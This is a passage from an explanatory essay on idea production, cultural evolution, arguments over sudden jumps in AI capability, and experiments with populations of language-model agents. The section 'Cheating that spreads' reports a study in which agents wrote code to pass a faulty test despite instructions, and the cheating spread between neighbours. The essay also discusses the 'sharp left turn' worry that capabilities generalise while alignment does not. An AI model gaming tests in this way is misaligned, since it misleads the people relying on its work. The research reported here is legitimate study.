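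Another objection is that the most populous countries should have industrialised first. In 1750 China had about 225 million people, India 175 million and the whole of Europe 140 million. Kremer answered that ideas spread. Belgium is richer than the much more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it makes better use of technology from elsewhere, not because it has invented more. The population that matters is everyone whose ideas can reach a country, so Kremer compared regions that had no contact with each other.

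He also allowed for the possibility that poorer people invent less. With $\alpha$ at two-thirds, doubling the population without improving technology cuts income per person by about 21 percent. If inventiveness rises with the cube of income, each person becomes half as inventive, which exactly cancels the doubling in their number. If inventiveness depends on income even more strongly, adding people without improving technology reduces total invention. Over the long run the feedback can still work, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays about the same.

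These are good answers to the objection that China and India refute the model, but they also mean that population size does little to explain where or when industry began. Kremer accepted that institutions and other local conditions can matter more than population over short periods and when comparing countries.

### The idea-production equation

Kremer's simple model assumes that the same number of people will always improve technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones thought this was arbitrary and proposed a more general equation:

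$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | The level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas |
| $dA/dt$ | The amount added to that stock each year |
| $N$ | The number of people looking for new ideas |
| $\delta$ | How productive research is, apart from the effects of the other terms |
| $\lambda$ | How total research output responds to more researchers. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they make one another more productive |
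| $\phi$ | How existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if people have already found the easiest ideas |

Kremer's model is the case where $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are both 1. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the percentage growth of technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta N^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

When $\phi$ is below 1, the denominator of this fraction grows as technology improves. A fixed number of researchers will keep making progress, but the percentage growth rate will fall. If $\phi$ is 0.5, for example, the rate halves when technology becomes four times as advanced.

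For growth to stay steady, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. If the number of researchers rises at a rate $n$, technology settles at a growth rate of

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\phi$ at 0.5, technology grows at 2 percent a year if the number of researchers grows at 1 percent. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology, $g_A$, falls towards zero.

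The same equation can produce hyperbolic growth in the past and steady growth today. In a Malthusian world, better technology increases the population, and the extra people can more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even if $\phi$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to the power of about two-thirds. In a modern economy, births no longer respond to technology in this way, so growth stops accelerating.

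Kremer estimated the two exponents by combining his historical result with the assumption that technology in modern economies improves by 2 percent a year while population grows by 1 percent. He got a $\phi$ of about 0.4 and a $\lambda$ of about 1.2. These values are rough because they rely on the historical pattern, which early population figures support poorly. A $\phi$ well above 1 is easier to rule out. If $\phi$ were 4, a doubling of technology like the one after the Second World War would have made technology improve eight times as fast.

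### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity falls by 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), and so halves about every ten years.

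Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across other products, industries and firms. As Conversable Economist (2020) summarises it, the number of researchers grows by multiples while productivity growth changes only slightly. According to the science and technology blog Nintil, a later study using the same approach outside the United States reached a similar conclusion.

Bloom and colleagues call ideas "harder to find" when each researcher produces a smaller percentage gain, so a researcher who adds the same absolute amount every year becomes less productive by this measure as the total grows. Chip researchers did far better than adding a constant amount, since doubling every two years for 40 years made chips about a million times denser. If $\lambda$ is 1, needing only 18 times as many researchers to sustain that pace implies a $\phi$ of about 0.8. Earlier discoveries must have helped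 later researchers a great deal, though not quite enough to keep the percentage rate constant without more people.

Progress in the wider economy may be much harder to sustain. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found further evidence that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If the yearly gain stays the same while the number of researchers multiplies, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms, which implies a $\phi$ below zero. Estimates of $\phi$ therefore range from below zero to about 0.8, depending on what one measures, but all are below 1.

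This is why steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. A society can add researchers for a while by moving people from other work. But if their number doubled every ten years, a field that began with one person in a thousand would need the entire population after about a century. After that, the number of researchers could grow only as fast as the population, unless machines could do research too.

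## Arguments from the human case to sudden jumps in AI

Machines could make up for a shortage of researchers only if they were good enough at research. Some writers on AI expect them to reach that level very suddenly, and their main historical example is the human species. Human brains are built much like those of other apes, but only humans have been to the Moon. If a fairly small change in brains had such a large effect, a small change in an AI system might too.

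### From bigger brains to Moon landings

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, started from the fact that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection produced both this increase and better wiring without foresight. Yudkowsky saw no sign that each improvement took longer to find than the last. He concluded that AI systems able to redesign themselves could improve much faster than brains did.

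Yudkowsky argues partly from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had little value, later generations would have kept the energy saving and had smaller brains. Brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. This is good evidence that more intelligence kept being useful during human evolution, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, we can learn very little from it about how large the returns were. The growth also seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today.

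Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system starts to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics or bioengineering. He compared this to humans, who did not evolve to build rockets but far outperform other animals in speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. Soares does not assume that the AI would redesign itself, because humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He worries that the system's abilities would carry over to new situations while its training to follow human wishes would not.

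The timing of human progress is a problem for this argument. Aircraft and spacecraft appeared only in the last 250 years, roughly 300,000 years after Homo sapiens did. Someone comparing humans with other animals 50,000 years ago would have noticed better tools and some jewellery, but no technology of that kind. Human brains may have been necessary for the Moon landings without themselves causing a sudden jump.

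Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at communicating, and the more these advantages explain human success, the less of it is due to better brains. If humans crossed a threshold once by starting to accumulate knowledge, AI can't gain from crossing it again. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be only just past the threshold, since AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills. He also noted that the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot.

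### Learning that died with the learner

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human history provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. He accepted that human abilities had grown very quickly by evolutionary standards, but attributed this to a peculiarity of evolution. Almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes. Once people could pass on part of what they had learned, each generation could build on the last.

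On this account, the learning that used to disappear was an overhang, an unused stock of resources or knowledge that allows a sudden jump once something unlocks it. Pope estimated its size by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

If culture preserves only one in 10,000 of these updates, about 126,000 remain. Pope counted a generation of evolution as a single update, so culture would be about 100,000 times faster than genes.

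The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends directly on the guess that culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn. If it preserved one part in a billion, culture would hardly be faster than genes. Much of what people learn also adds nothing to culture. Each generation, for example, has to learn to walk and talk again.

It is also misleading to count a generation of evolution as one update, because selection acts on many genes in many individuals at once. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that the information a population gains from selection in one generation, $\Delta D$, has an upper limit:

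$$\Delta D \le kNC$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $C$ measures how much individuals differ in reproductive success, and $k$ is 2 when selection acts on both parents. If $N$ is 10,000 and the variance in relative reproductive success is 0.1, the limit is about 1,400 bits per generation.

A similar calculation for learning gives a much larger number. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person processes about 10 bits of information a second, or 6.3 billion bits over 20 years. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of that, it keeps 630,000 bits from one person, about 440 times as much as evolution could add to the whole population. The true ratio could be higher, because evolution rarely reaches its limit and different people learn different things, or lower, because people don't remember everything they process. *Where Should Language Sit in a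 Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the 10-bit figure is contested. Pope's conclusion that culture can be much faster than genes is plausible, but 100,000 is only one of many possible answers.

Measured differences between the rates of cultural and biological change are far smaller. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) compared 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, such as arrowheads and pots, with 503 rates for animal bodies. Artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animal bodies over one year and 5.7 times as fast over 1,000 years. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that Armand Leroi and colleagues found no general difference when they compared pop songs, cars, novels and medical articles with finches, moths and a snail. But they had chosen animals that evolve unusually fast.

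Neither study refutes Pope, because both measure how fast features change rather than how much know-how people accumulate. For example, a gun barrel can be the same length as a blowpipe but take much more know-how to make. But nobody has observed culture changing 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Pope's account also has trouble with timing. Paige and Perreault's stone tools suggest that know-how was already accumulating 600,000 years ago, long before the rapid changes that followed the ice age. A simple calculation shows how an important change in learning could take so long to have its full effect. Suppose each generation adds one unit of know-how and keeps a fraction $r$ of what it inherited. The total eventually levels off at

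$$K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge. If people keep 90 percent of what they inherit, the total levels off at 10 units. If they keep 99.9 percent, it levels off at 1,000, but it takes about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, to get nearly two-thirds of the way there. A small improvement in learning can therefore have a very large effect without causing a sudden jump.

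### Does AI training have an overhang?

Pope thinks AI developers waste far less learning than evolution did. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, which they keep. They also use small models to plan the large one. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. To waste learning as evolution did, a developer would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the program and start again.

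Developers train many new models from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Even if developers could recover all the computing power used to train the old models, they would gain little.

Pope still thought AI could improve quickly, because AI systems might take over AI research or find new training data for themselves. He expected both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thought researchers could study them on a small scale first.

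His argument about computing power is strong, but AI systems might have other overhangs. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new conversation, and find that the model had not retained it. This looks a lot like learning that is lost when the learner dies. The amount lost may be small, though, because the conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

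Published research may contain another overhang. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, says that the data needed to answer a scientific question often already exists somewhere in hundreds of thousands of poorly analysed papers. An AI system that had read them all might combine findings that no single person has seen together. In the models of merging toolkits, two groups that met and combined what they knew went on to produce a burst of new technology. Nobody has measured how many useful combinations remain in the scientific literature, so the size of a similar burst from AI is hard to predict.

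### Animals with traditions of their own

Kulveit mainly objected that Pope had misunderstood the human case. Many animals pass on information without genes. Parents teach their young, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Because passing on information this way is so useful, Kulveit doubted that evolution would have left an enormous gain unused until humans appeared. He also noted that monkeys have neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another monkey do the same. He took this as a sign that brains could copy much behaviour before human culture existed.

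There is good evidence that animal traditions can change over time. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) describes a young Japanese macaque called Imo, who in 1953 began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were washing their potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste. New Caledonian crows make leaf tools in three designs, which seem to have come from a single original. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) cites leafcutter ants, whose young queens carry fungus from their mother's nest to start a new colony.

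Kulveit suggested that human culture was a new evolutionary process, in which ideas spread between brains and compete, and not just more information passing between generations. Something small, such as the first use of symbols, could have started it even if brains had not become better at copying. Such a process could begin suddenly. Pope compared how much learning is wasted in evolution and in AI development, but this comparison would not show whether AI systems were close to starting such a process.

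Pope answered that animals' channels for passing on information are already full. A young animal may get a useful head start from its parents, but that head start stays about the same size across generations, while what humans pass on keeps growing. Pope also said that an overhang might be necessary but not sufficient for a jump. Kulveit replied that animals may be able to pass on more but don't because it isn't worth the effort. He also complained that the broader version of Pope's claim was harder to refute and less relevant to AI.

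Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, support part of Kulveit's position and part of Pope's. They conclude that animal cultures can accumulate changes and copy them accurately, as Kulveit's objection requires. But ASU News reports Morgan's view that these cultures eventually stop developing, as do other kinds of inheritance outside the genes, which fits Pope's answer about head starts. Morgan thinks animal cultures stop because of how animals think. Animals may find it hard to imagine a long procedure with subgoals, such as cooking breakfast. If so, humans gained more than a better way of passing on what they had learned, which is closer to Kulveit's view.

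Other researchers doubt that animal culture accumulates much. According to *The transition from animal to human culture*, animal traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve. The disagreement matters for AI because nobody can confidently rule out a similar jump in AI without knowing what caused the one in humans.

Byrnes thinks Pope left out two things culture needs. Besides passing on ideas, people have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them. A scientist who finds a mistake can stop believing it, and the next textbook can leave it out. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models could judge ideas but could permanently build on those judgements only during training. He expected systems that could do all this to go far beyond human knowledge, though probably more gradually than in a single training run.

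AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, where software can check a proof. Byrnes was more interested in whether they could make similar progress in fields like economics or military strategy, which have no such checker. People developed mathematics for thousands of years without proof-checking software, so human progress evidently does not require a reliable checker.

### Whether the human jump is still evidence

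Pope concluded that if the cause of the human jump doesn't apply to AI, human history should have no effect on forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought this went too far. He argued that if human technology had improved steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably treat that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so the lack of steady improvement must count at least a little in favour of a jump.

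Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but the evidence could still be weak. If a neighbour's house burns down because of old wiring, someone with new wiring learns that houses can burn but gains little new reason to expect a fire in their own. The human case is stronger evidence than this only to the extent that the same causes apply to AI.

Mowshowitz also compared AI systems that seek out new training data to people who create material for teaching others, especially their children. He then asked why an AI jump would need an overhang as large as evolution's, since many copies of a capable AI researcher, working at machine speed, could greatly accelerate progress with a much smaller advantage. This is his better objection, because progress could be very fast even if Pope is right about evolution. But it relies on claims about AI research, which need evidence from AI rather than from prehistory.

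### Are leaps in intelligence always social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence in human history came from new ways of thinking together, without any upgrade to individual brains. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. They think there may never be a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

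The human evidence supports some of the three historical examples better than others. The strongest is that language created a cultural ratchet, which let people use knowledge without rediscovering it. The ratchet is well established, but its connection to language is less certain, because nobody knows when language began and people without a fully modern language may have been able to teach difficult skills.

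Their second example is that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could record grain without knowing what the accounts did for the wider economy. This is plausible for large societies, as the Seshat data suggested, but writing came too late to explain why change first sped up.

The third is that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of their habitats. Studies of human toolkits cannot test this directly, because they measure technology rather than intelligence. But they give some reason for caution, because the risk of going hungry predicted foragers' toolkits better than population size did.

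Evans and colleagues also go too far in saying that individual brains played no part in earlier leaps. Brains grew much larger during human evolution, and in Fogarty and colleagues' model a population gains little from extra people once it nears the limit of what its members can imagine. The social explanation is much stronger for the last 50,000 years, when brains probably changed less and technology changed far more.

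Even if every past leap came from changes in how people lived and worked together, the next one might not. A person's brain can't grow much larger, partly because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so people could become much more capable only by working together and making better tools. AI developers can connect many systems, but they can also build a bigger or better individual system.

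### Matching the human story to AI

The arguments above often treat parts of the human story as equivalent to parts of AI development. The closest matches are these:

| Term | In human history | Nearest match in AI | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | About 25 years between parents and children | One major model to the next | Developers can replace a model within months and can also continue training an old one |
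| Memory | Brains, and later writing | Weights, conversations and saved files | Weights can last indefinitely, but models often forget a conversation when it ends |
| Copying | Watching, teaching and practising | Copying weights, or training on another model's output | Copies of weights are exact |
| Population | People who can learn and invent | Agents running at the same time | Many agents may be copies of one model |
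| Contact | Visits, marriage and trade | Messages, shared files and shared training data | Agents can share large amounts of text almost instantly |

Exact copying removes the central problem in Henrich's model, that most learners fall short of the expert. It also removes lucky mistakes, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero and skill stays the same whatever the population. One stored file can preserve an ability that a human group might need hundreds of learners to keep, but improvements must come from elsewhere, such as further training. Copying becomes imperfect again when developers train one model on another's output, because the new model has to learn the skill from examples.

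The number of agents can also greatly overstate their effective population. If 1,000 agents all run copies of one model, Deffner and colleagues' formula gives an effective population of 1, because they all got their abilities from the same source. They can do far more work than one agent, but they may have many of the same ideas. Giving them different tasks and separate notes could make them more varied, but constant contact could make them more alike again. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups whose members saw everyone's recipes never developed both lines of recipes they needed.

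The biggest difference is that the first modern humans could learn only from the people they met, while a language model starts with a large part of what people have written down over thousands of years. The model therefore skips the long period in which small groups built up basic know-how, but later models can't get that head start a second time. The written record also leaves out many skills that people learn by practice, as well as everything nobody has discovered yet. To learn those things, AI systems need other sources, such as experiments or trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

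## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together. Researchers can test this idea on a small scale by giving groups of agents a task and varying how many there are and which agents see whose work. A group uses more computing power than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. The earliest experiments addressed the simpler question of whether the pattern of contact within a group matters.

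### Early experiments on contact

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAPIENS, a system in which ten programs played a game about combining elements into new ones. The programs used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. They could also pass records of their attempts to their neighbours.

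In one task, as in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, players had to follow two paths and then combine the results. At least one program succeeded in 65 percent of runs when the programs worked in pairs and sometimes visited other pairs, but none succeeded in any run when all ten shared with one another. Programs that shared nothing were not significantly worse than the visiting pairs on this task. On another task, where only one path in ten led to the best result, the visiting pairs beat every alternative, including no sharing.

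In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six copies of the language model GPT-3.5 play a similar game. Visiting pairs again did better than fully connected groups, but only when the researchers automatically gave each agent its neighbours' discoveries. Otherwise, agents were slow to use the discoveries they could see, and how they were connected made no difference.

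### Why a headcount of agents misleads

A newer experiment shows how little a group of identical agents can gain from its size. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's map-searching game with 16 copies of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b. In the original game, better-connected groups of people had done better. In each of the new experiment's 15 rounds, every agent picked a point on a grid and could see the earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers compared eight networks, some of which spread information in fewer steps than others.

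The network made no significant difference to these agents. Agents chose the exact centre of the grid first in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so 16 agents learned no more from the first round than one would have. The researchers then added a sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and better-connected groups did slightly better than less-connected ones, as had happened with humans. The gap between the best and worst networks was less than three points, so starting in different places mattered much more than who was connected to whom.

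Even the agents that started at random soon bunched together. They chose a point close to a neighbour's last one 86 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the people in the original experiment. The researchers tested only one model, so other models or instructions might produce different behaviour.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to measure how much copies of a model duplicate one another. If $N$ agents give answers with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide as much independent evidence as

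$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

agents. With no correlation, 30 agents count as 30. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as slightly fewer than two, and adding more agents can never raise the total above two.

Bertalanič and Fortuna had groups of fairly small models answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applied the same formula to errors in forecasting:

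| Group | Number of agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Debating copies, hard multiple-choice questions | 30 | About 1.2 |
| Debating copies, mathematical word problems | 30 | About 1.8 |
| Copies revising without seeing others' answers, same word problems | 30 | About 6 |
| Copies of one model, forecasting | 10 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families, forecasting | 10 | 2.2 |

A simulated prediction market of ten identical agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, changing how agents communicated did not remove the limit on their effective number, but mixing different models raised it. Giving agents different personas may take fewer resources than mixing models, and *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that it made their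 outputs less alike and improved their success rate.

These numbers can make groups look worse than they are. The figures for debate measure how varied the answers are, so agents count as redundant even when they all agree on the right answer. The tests also used short questions, which gave agents no time to learn different things.

### Teams on the same budget

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours each on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. A program scored every attempt, and only the best solution counted. The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten and, on four of the tasks, one team of 100. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, and teammates shared their results on a forum.

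The ten small teams beat the lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores averaged 27 percent higher across all 12. They also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 percent. Teams helped most on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded. On the proof task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best team scored 55.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If attempts are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ attempts should score

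$$\mu + a_n\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of one attempt and $\sigma$ is the spread. The factor $a_n$ rises slowly with the number of attempts, from 0 for one to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. An attempt can be the work of either a lone agent or a team.

On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is just its average. Extra attempts help for the same reason that extra people do in Henrich's model, with similarly diminishing returns.

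Adding agents to a single team eventually lowered its average score. On all four tasks, teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64, perhaps because teammates copied one another too quickly. In one run with a small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Members of the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment converged on one path in a similar way.

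The evidence about large teams is thin, however, because the researchers ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have missed useful older findings. The ten small teams never exchanged anything, so the experiment can't show whether combining their separate discoveries would have worked even better.

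Giving one agent more time helped much less than adding a second agent, at least on the one task tested. Doubling an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while having two agents work together for six hours each raised it by 5.4 points. Using a better model came closer to matching a team. At the same price, teams of the small model beat five agents running the stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

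Other comparisons have found smaller gains or even losses. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that two ways of combining agents scored 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points higher than repeatedly sampling one model with a similar amount of computing. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), which used a route-planning problem, a method in which agents interacted produced routes 5 to 7 percent longer than the best of several independent attempts.

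The way agents cooperate may explain some of these differences. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "coordination tax", which arises because agents have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent keeps everything in one memory. Wang and colleagues found that coordination was a particularly heavy burden when one agent assigned all the work and the others could not read one another's findings. On the three tasks they report, teams organized this way did worse than single agents.

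### What agents share

Even a well-connected group may pass on the wrong information. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) searched for better rules for who shares what, with whom and when. A language model wrote the rules as short programs, and the researchers tested them on ten simulated players of an element-combining game. The model then wrote new rules based on earlier ones, favoring those that had worked well. With the best rule, groups discovered 37 percent more elements in 150 turns than with the best standard way of sharing.

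The successful rules chose what to share based on what each player already knew. Some sent a recipe to a player who had one of the ingredients but not the result. Another reported failed combinations to players who had both ingredients and might otherwise waste a turn combining them. Several divided the players into groups that explored different branches, and some of these increased sharing between groups later in the game.

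The researchers then kept the same contacts and timing but picked the shared information at random. Average discoveries under the top rules fell from 88 elements to 67, about as many as players found with no sharing at all. In this game, contact helped only when players received information they could use. The rules also gave groups of 20 a larger advantage (49 percent) than groups of six (17 percent). This may be because a player could take in only 20 pieces of information per turn, so choosing well mattered more when there was more to choose from.

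Colas and colleagues designed the simulated players to make choices as people do. When they tried the rules on language-model agents, the advantage was 16 percent. The rules also depend on a central program that has access to what everyone knows. No band of foragers had anything like this, but AI developers could build it.

### Notes that outlive their authors

Cumulative culture also requires knowledge to outlast the individuals who found it. *TerraLingua* (2026) tested this with populations that began with 20 language-model agents on a grid where food was scarce. Agents lived for at most 100 time steps, but they could produce offspring and leave written notes, or artifacts, for others to read and change. Early notes recorded meetings and offers to cooperate, and some later ones set out detailed plans for sharing energy.

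The researchers ran each version of this world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. A separate AI system identified which notes drew on earlier ones. In the main version, the longest chain of notes averaged 175 links. When agents could write notes but not read them, chains stayed short, even though the populations lasted about 2,250 steps on average, compared with 1,670 in the main version. In a version with plentiful food and longer memories, the longest chain averaged 102 links.

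The result for unreadable notes is partly true by definition, since agents can hardly build on notes they can't see. Long chains are also weak evidence of progress. In the main version, only about 0.4 percent of notes received a medium or high score for novelty, and a plan can go through many edits without helping anyone find more food. The experiment shows that artificial populations can maintain and extend a written record over many lifetimes, but it is much weaker evidence that the populations were becoming more capable.

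### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that only a program written to cheat could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. The experiment ran for five rounds in 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that submitted honest work in each network.

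Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

The comparison between neighbours can't establish cause by itself, because agents in later rounds had both more cheating neighbours and more time to start cheating. But Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised cheating by the model GPT-4.1 from 9 to 86 percent. This is strong evidence that agents learn behaviour from each other, including behaviour their instructions forbid.

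The cheating spread quickly but did not last. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, none cheated. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. The habit was mostly lost when the conversation ended, much as a skill can be lost with the person who has it.

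Models also differed greatly in how easily other agents influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. All the agents in the large networks ran one of the more easily influenced models, so a cheat might spread less easily through a mixed population.

### Mathematics from single prompts

Some of the most impressive results from AI did not come from agents building on one another's work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

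These results are evidence against the idea that AI needs a society of agents to make discoveries. They are easier to reconcile with the population size hypothesis, because training on human writing gave the model a very large effective cultural population even when it worked alone.

Experiments with people suggest that already knowing what objects are can give inventors a valuable head start. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) asked 1,243 people to invent things by combining items such as stones and branches. When abstract symbols replaced the familiar objects, people did no better than chance, even if they could learn from others. Language models rely on meaning in a similar way. When Nisioti and colleagues replaced the names of elements with random letters, GPT-3.5's success rate on simple tasks fell from 90 to 50 percent.

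The mathematics results leave open whether teams would have helped. A single prompt limits what people type, but the model may still try many approaches before answering. Wang and colleagues found that teams helped most on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded, so the roughly 3,600 problems without a reported result would be a good test of whether a group could do better on the same budget.

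## Measured accelerations in AI capability and changes in training data

OpenAI's model solved its mathematics problems mostly from single prompts, so its ability must have come from its training rather than from other agents. In 2024 developers changed how they train such models, and measured progress in AI sped up the same year. If the new training caused the speedup, AI has already gone through one sudden acceleration, and it is much better documented than any in human history.

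### Two measures of ability

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability $\theta$. Each benchmark has a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score is

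$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from benchmark results. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, which links the old, easy ones to the new, hard ones. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 27 percent and GPT-5 would get 73 percent.

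Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the other main measure, the time horizon. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour, even if it spends only minutes on each.

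Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that neither scale has equal steps, unlike degrees Celsius. A higher score suggests that one model is better than another but not how much better, so the same progress could look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. This is a problem for any claim that progress has doubled. It matters less when comparing models released at about the same time, because stretching a scale doesn't change which ranks higher.

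### Finding a break in a trend

A trend has a break if two lines with different slopes fit it better than one. Epoch AI looked for a break in the record ECI scores that 17 models set from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90 percent.

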